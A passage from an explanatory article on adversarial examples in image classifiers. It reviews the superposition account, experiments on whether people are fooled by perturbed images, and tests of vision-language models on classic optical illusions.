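Recent work suggests that such artefacts may come from superposition. A layer of a network often has to represent more properties of the input than it has dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions. Researchers also call these properties "features", which in this context means things the network represents internally. Few of the properties are present in any ordinary picture, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many of them at once. Suppose 200 unrelated properties each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the network's reading for "gibbon", although the picture is no more like a gibbon than before.

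Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a task with an indisputable right answer. Each input was a list of numbers divided into groups, and the correct class was the group with the largest total, so the researchers could recalculate it after every attack. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions, the attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps.

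Transfer between networks ranged from 5 per cent, when the inputs were unrelated, to 98 per cent, when strong correlations among the inputs forced every network into a similar arrangement. Networks can therefore share an error because they compress the data in the same way, which weakens the assumption behind the estimates by Crawford and colleagues.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues forced CIFAR-10 networks to pass everything through a narrow layer, then compared how an attack was predicted to affect other classes with how it actually affected them. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

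Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In an ImageNet network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they could not directly change the amount of superposition in that network, and could only estimate it from how well a second model reconstructed the network's activity. They also suggest, but did not test, that the mislabelled pictures in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues taught something useful because the perturbations were mixtures of useful features that interfered with one another.

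### How much of the word "illusion" survives

Under all these explanations, the network misidentifies the animal, as long as "panda" refers to an animal and not to a pattern of pixels. They differ on whether it also misperceives the image. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it often doesn't, because the pattern it associates with gibbons is in the image. Its mistake would then resemble human illusions in another way, because many of them also come from cues that are usually reliable.

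| Explanation | What the network gets wrong | What survives of "illusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | It gives a baseless answer in a region it never learned about | The error, but no helpful rule behind it |
| Near-linear behaviour | It adds up faint clues that somebody has arranged | Most of it, since adding up clues usually works |
| Errors in noise | It makes one of many ordinary mistakes | The error, with no account of how it arises |
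| Non-robust features | It draws a false conclusion from a real pattern | The misleading cue, but not the misperception |
| Bugs in one network | It has a blind spot that similar networks do not share | Little, since most people share the same illusions |
| Artefacts | It treats a by-product of its own processing as a sign of the class | Nearly all of it, since Buckner counts perceptual illusions as artefacts |
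| Superposition | It registers a property that is not in the picture | Most of it, including the misperception |

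## Whether people and models are fooled by the same images

The competing explanations of adversarial examples lead to different predictions about people. If a perturbation exploits a quirk of one network, people should not respond to it. If it contains a faint but real sign of a gibbon, people might respond to it too, without noticing. Since 2018, researchers have tested these predictions by showing people pictures designed to fool networks. Others have shown models the illusions that fool people.

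### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

Elsayed and colleagues chose the conditions most likely to reveal an effect. Nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain, so they relied on transfer and designed each picture to fool ten networks at once. They also added a layer to each network that blurs a picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does.

The photographs came from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack pushed each photograph towards the other class in its pair, with an ε of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. People can see changes of that size, but given time to look, they can generally still tell what the photograph shows.

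Thirty-eight people took part, each completing between 140 and 950 trials. They looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each, which interrupted further processing of the picture. They pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "cat" or "dog". At that speed people make mistakes even with ordinary photographs, so a small effect can show up in their error rate. The short exposure also leaves little time for signals to travel back from later to earlier stages of vision, feedback that the ten networks lacked.

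Because any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern has the same contrast and texture, but its light and dark spots no longer line up with the parts of the photograph for which the attack calculated them. If the "plus" and "minus" pixels of the toy classifier were scattered at random, the pixel changes in a flipped attack would raise the score about as often as they lowered it, and would nearly cancel out. The flipped patterns also had little effect on real networks, changing fewer than 1.5 per cent of the labels on two networks that had played no part in making the pictures. The intended attacks succeeded on those networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time.

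People made more mistakes with the intended perturbations than with the flipped ones. The statistical evidence was strong for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the average increase in errors as 4 to 9 percentage points.

They present this result as the first of their own experiments, but it is not a second confirmation. They acknowledge in their data statement that the experiment first appeared in the 2018 paper, and the number of people, the exposure times and ε are the same in both. The seven researchers who wrote the 2018 paper also helped write the later one.

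The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that the intended perturbation hides the features that identify a dog, and someone who can't make out the dog may press "cat". Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly larger ε of 40, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog". People still chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three image groups, most often with spiders and snakes and least often with vegetables.

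These trials are the best evidence that the perturbations contain something people register as a sign of the target class. The perturbations may still have raised the error rate in the main trials partly by covering up what the original pictures showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed perturbed pictures of cats and dogs to 50 other people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the control pictures.

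Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the attack had broken up some edges, strengthened others, changed textures and used dark areas, but they did not test how the perturbations work. In their most striking example, four of the six people who glimpsed a perturbed spider called it a snake, compared with one of the four who glimpsed the original. They describe such pictures as "a new class of illusions" shared by models and the brain.

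The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues does not refute the "crocodile conjecture" of Wichmann and Geirhos, because it used much larger image changes (about 12.5 per cent of the brightness range) and shorter viewing times than the conjecture allows.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out which label a network had given a picture. They told online participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people and five sets of adversarial images, none designed with human vision in mind.

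Half of the experiments used 48 of the evolved patterns that look like nothing in particular but that AlexNet labels confidently. Most participants guessed which label the network had given each pattern. Some chose between its label and a random one, or between its first and second choices ("bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob), while others chose from all 48 labels. Another group was simply asked "What is this?" and chose from the same 48 labels.

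The remaining experiments used images resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures, such as an orange that a network labels a power drill. For the digits, people had to say which number the machine had identified, and they were not allowed to answer with the original number.

In each experiment, 81 to 98 per cent of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures. They suggested that this would hold for any attack that makes visible changes and transfers between models, provided the models recognise ordinary pictures as well as people do.

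They did not extend the claim to the panda image, and doubted that anyone could label it a gibbon even when given only two labels to choose from. They thought this was weak evidence about how people recognise objects, because the change may be too small for the eye to detect or even for the screen to display.

Instead of comparing adversarial images to optical illusions, they suggest that networks cannot separate how things look from what they are, an idea Buckner discusses. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one, but a classifier must choose whichever of its labels fits best, as the people in these experiments had to. On this account, the golden blob does look like a bagel, and neither the network nor the person who says so is under an illusion.

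### How much agreement there was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who beat chance says nothing about how far they beat it. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, pure guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, many people would agree with the machine blindfolded:

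P(two or more matches) + ½ × P(one match) = 26.4% + 18.6% = 45%

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on half of the pictures or more. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated each experiment as the average share of pictures on which a person and the network agreed. The last column of the table adds a simple correction for guessing. If people recognise the machine's label in a share g of cases and otherwise guess at random, then

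g = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Pictures and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48.4% |
| Evolved patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23.2% |
| Evolved patterns, machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
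| Evolved patterns, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Static, one picture of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Altered digits, nine possible answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Noise in one corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47.0% |
| Textured objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19.1% |

A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. For example, one evolved pattern that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like one. When people had to guess which of 48 labels the network had chosen, their agreement with it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures, and their most popular answer differed from the network's for three quarters of the pictures.

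Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, which rule out most random labels. They took ten of the evolved patterns and offered four labels for each. For example, AlexNet labels one pattern, which contains a glowing orange curve, "volcano". Some people chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while others chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could involve a glowing orange curve. Agreement with AlexNet was 49.8 per cent with random alternatives but only 28.5 per cent with similar ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent. After correction for guessing, agreement fell from about 33 per cent to 5.

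The researchers chose the similar labels by their own judgement, and somebody else might have chosen easier ones. The test is still fair in one important way, because the network also had these three labels among its 999 alternatives and gave "volcano" a probability above 99 per cent. A person shown a photograph of a real volcano would not choose "table lamp" either.

Dujmović and colleagues varied the pictures in their other experiments. They had five evolved patterns for each class, and the network was equally confident about all of them. People's agreement with the network was well above chance on the patterns that other people had judged most like the class, and below chance on those judged least like it. Agreement was close to chance on patterns evolved to fool a digit classifier. The researchers also made new static-like pictures to fool two networks trained on photographs. People did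 no better than chance on these overall, or on any single picture.

The last experiment most directly tests the idea that people can decipher whatever transfers between networks. It used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People's agreement with the networks was well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when they were similar-looking. So people can often tell that a picture looks more like the networks' label than like an unrelated object, but the details that lead networks to a particular label seem to mean little to them.

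Dujmović and colleagues also rejected poor eyesight as the main explanation for the difference. The same algorithm had produced patterns that people could match to a label and patterns that they couldn't, and many attacks change plainly visible properties, such as an object's colour or position. In their view, people see many of the features that networks use but ignore them.

### Tiny changes and unlimited time

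Most of these pictures either looked like nothing recognizable or contained obvious noise, so the experiments provide little evidence about barely visible changes to photographs. In the rest of their experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, people saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a member of a named class. Both copies had the same obvious subject, so people could not use it to choose between them.

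They varied the pairs to rule out different explanations, with nearly 400 people in each experiment:

- One experiment showed two copies of, say, a cat, one altered to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. People might prefer the first copy merely because the attack had sharpened it.
- Another compared a copy altered towards a wrong class with a copy whose perturbation the researchers had mirrored from left to right. Mirroring keeps the amount of change the same, although the two copies may not look equally distorted. A separate test found that the unmirrored copies did look more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.
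- A third altered one photograph towards two different wrong classes, and asked in some blocks of trials which copy was more like the first class and in others which was more like the second. A general preference for sharper or noisier pictures could not explain choices that changed with the question.

In all three experiments, people's choices were biased in the direction the networks predicted. The average bias was 3 to 5 percentage points when the question was about the photograph's own class, and 5 to 7 points when it was about other classes. The bias grew with ε but was detectable even when no pixel changed by more than two brightness steps.

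The design of the network mattered more than the layer that imitates the eye's blurring, which made little difference. People tended to choose pictures made with transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, over those made with convolutional networks, which build up from small areas. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people were somewhat more likely to choose the picture whose perturbation contained stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits the view that some perturbations contain real signs of a class.

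### Why a reliable bias is different from being fooled

In the experiment with two wrong classes, people chose the copy that the networks favoured in 52 per cent of trials at an ε of 2. A network not used to make the images chose that copy in 85.3 per cent of trials. After the same correction for guessing, the perturbation determined about 4 per cent of people's choices and 71 per cent of the network's.

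An effect this small can still be reliable because the experiment collected so many choices. Each person made 96 choices that counted, or 24 at each ε if the trials were evenly divided. For one person, chance alone typically moves the result by about 10 percentage points, which would hide a bias of 2 points completely. For 389 people, there are about 9,300 choices, and the typical chance variation is

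0.5 / √9,336 ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. A bias of 2 points is nearly four times that, so it is very unlikely to be an accident. The statistical test shows that the bias exists, not that it is large.

Whether people were fooled also depends on what they were asked. Somebody who decides which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat doesn't believe that either is a cat, and neither answer is a mistake. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed people one altered picture and asked what it was, people made relatively few errors, even at an ε of 16. An illusion such as the Müller-Lyer figure gives most viewers a clear and wrong impression of the lines, whereas the perturbation in the two-picture experiments moved an almost even choice slightly to one side.

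Small biases could still matter if they affected enough people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that an altered photograph might make a politician seem more trustworthy to a large audience, but they tested only images of everyday objects and animals.

The researchers suggest several reasons why people resist these changes so much better than networks. People learn to see from a richer world than a collection of photographs, and they use vision for many purposes besides naming objects. The human visual system also represents depth and individual objects, and has extensive feedback connections. The researchers cite evidence that networks with some of these properties are also harder to fool. Inattention may also account for a little of the difference, since a distracted person will choose at random.

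### Changes guided by robust models

Small changes to an image can affect people much more when they are made using an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared four versions of the same network, one trained in the ordinary way and three trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They used each version to alter photographs from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. People online then saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose one of the nine groups.

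The researchers limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to any one pixel. The largest total they report in detail is 30, measured as the straight-line distance between the two pictures when each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. A picture has 150,528 such values, so a change spread evenly over all of them would be

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognising an animal, and neither did perturbations designed with the ordinary network. With the most effective robust network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal.

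Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen answer. When they altered a picture towards a particular group, people named that group 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the total change, had almost no effect. The method also worked starting from an arbitrary internet photograph (55 per cent) or random noise (70 per cent). Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very short glimpse.

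These results fit the distinction between robust and non-robust features. An adversarially trained network makes little use of non-robust features, so an attack on it has to alter features that also matter to people. The match is imperfect, since a change had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a similar robust network.

Gaziv and colleagues call the altered pictures "wormholes" between categories and regard people's sensitivity to them as a previously undetected weakness in human vision. That sensitivity is a weakness only if people are wrong about the pictures. If an attack gives a photograph of a dog enough features of a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues had already warned that researchers who fool people given unlimited viewing time would need a better standard of truth than people's own labels.

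By Goodfellow's standard, the altered picture is still a photograph of a dog, so most viewers made an error. But while a ruler can show that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal in length, no similar test can settle what this picture looks like, and a viewer who learns how it was made might still say that it now looks like a cat. The experiment shows convincingly that robust networks and people respond to many of the same features, but it is weaker evidence that both are under the same illusion.

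### Pictures that divide people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, avoided the problem of the right answer by generating pictures that may not have one. They started from the idea that an image near a network's decision boundary might also be ambiguous to people. One of their methods uses two classifiers and an image generator, and looks for a picture, x, that minimises

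loss of classifier A for "3" + loss of classifier B for "7"

The generator was trained on handwriting, so it keeps the result close to a plausible digit. When both losses are low, the classifiers confidently assign the picture different labels.

After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures of digits. For nearly 80 per cent of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits. They counted a picture as successfully dividing people if it met that threshold and each intended digit received at least a tenth of the answers. Pictures averaged about six answers each, so a single answer for the less popular digit was usually enough to meet the second condition, and that answer could have been a slip.

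Networks retrained on everyone's answers became about 20 percentage points better at predicting what a person would say about such pictures. Further training on each person's own answers added about 5 points, with better predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

In a final experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to make pictures that particular pairs of people would read differently. Eighteen people each judged about 500 digits, and the researchers trained a network to imitate each person. They then used pairs of these networks to generate new digits meant to look like, say, a 3 to one person and a 5 to the other. Compared with the original pictures, one person answered 3 and the other 5, regardless of who gave which answer, about 3 percentage points more often. Among those cases, the share in which each person gave the digit intended for them was about 12 points higher.

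The effect is modest, but it shows that people differ predictably in how they read ambiguous digits, much as they differed over the colours of the dress in the 2015 photograph. An ambiguous digit that nobody wrote has no correct reading, so neither person in a pair is fooled.

### Whether models see human illusions

Some image networks respond to classic illusions roughly as people do. Yang and colleagues describe work by Benjamin and colleagues in which networks trained only to recognise objects showed human-like biases in illusions of brightness and size. Kubota and colleagues trained networks to match people's judgements of illusions, and some of these networks showed stronger effects than people do.

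Image generators can share subtler features of human perception, such as the Thatcher effect. A face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but the change is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, by adding noise to each picture and measuring how badly they then predicted it. The best models reproduced the effect: altering the features raised their error far more in upright faces than in inverted ones. The highest correlation between a model's results and people's ratings of individual faces was 0.84.

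Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, are harder to test because their training data includes descriptions of the famous illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known figures to remove the illusion, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro still treated most of them as illusions.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 newer models on original illusions and on copies altered to reverse the correct answer. GPT-5 answered correctly on 91.7 per cent of the originals but only 4.5 per cent of the altered copies. When the researchers removed the patterns that cause the illusion, it answered correctly on 52.2 per cent of the altered pictures, so it could often detect the difference. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell less sharply, from 67.9 per cent on the originals to 27.6 per cent on the altered copies, and the smaller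 Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered copies than on the originals.

Models can do much better on illusions when the images and questions are prepared for them. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) weakened the misleading parts of each picture, changed the questions and took the majority of five answers. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90.5 per cent accuracy on 630 images.

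In the most careful test so far, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about new drawings of 25 illusions, each with a reversed version and a control without the parts that cause the effect. Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked which line was *actually* longer, but it usually did when asked which line *looked* longer, even after the question had stated that the lines were equal. When Sonnet could reason first and named one side, its choice matched the one people would make in 85 per cent of cases, and its answers reversed when the illusion was reversed in figures such as the Müller-Lyer lines and the checker shadow.

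This resembles how an illusion persists for a person who knows the truth. But both models reported illusions in the controls for several figures, including a triangle that was no longer there. Watanabe concludes that the results could reflect something like human perception, or just the models having learned how people describe these pictures.
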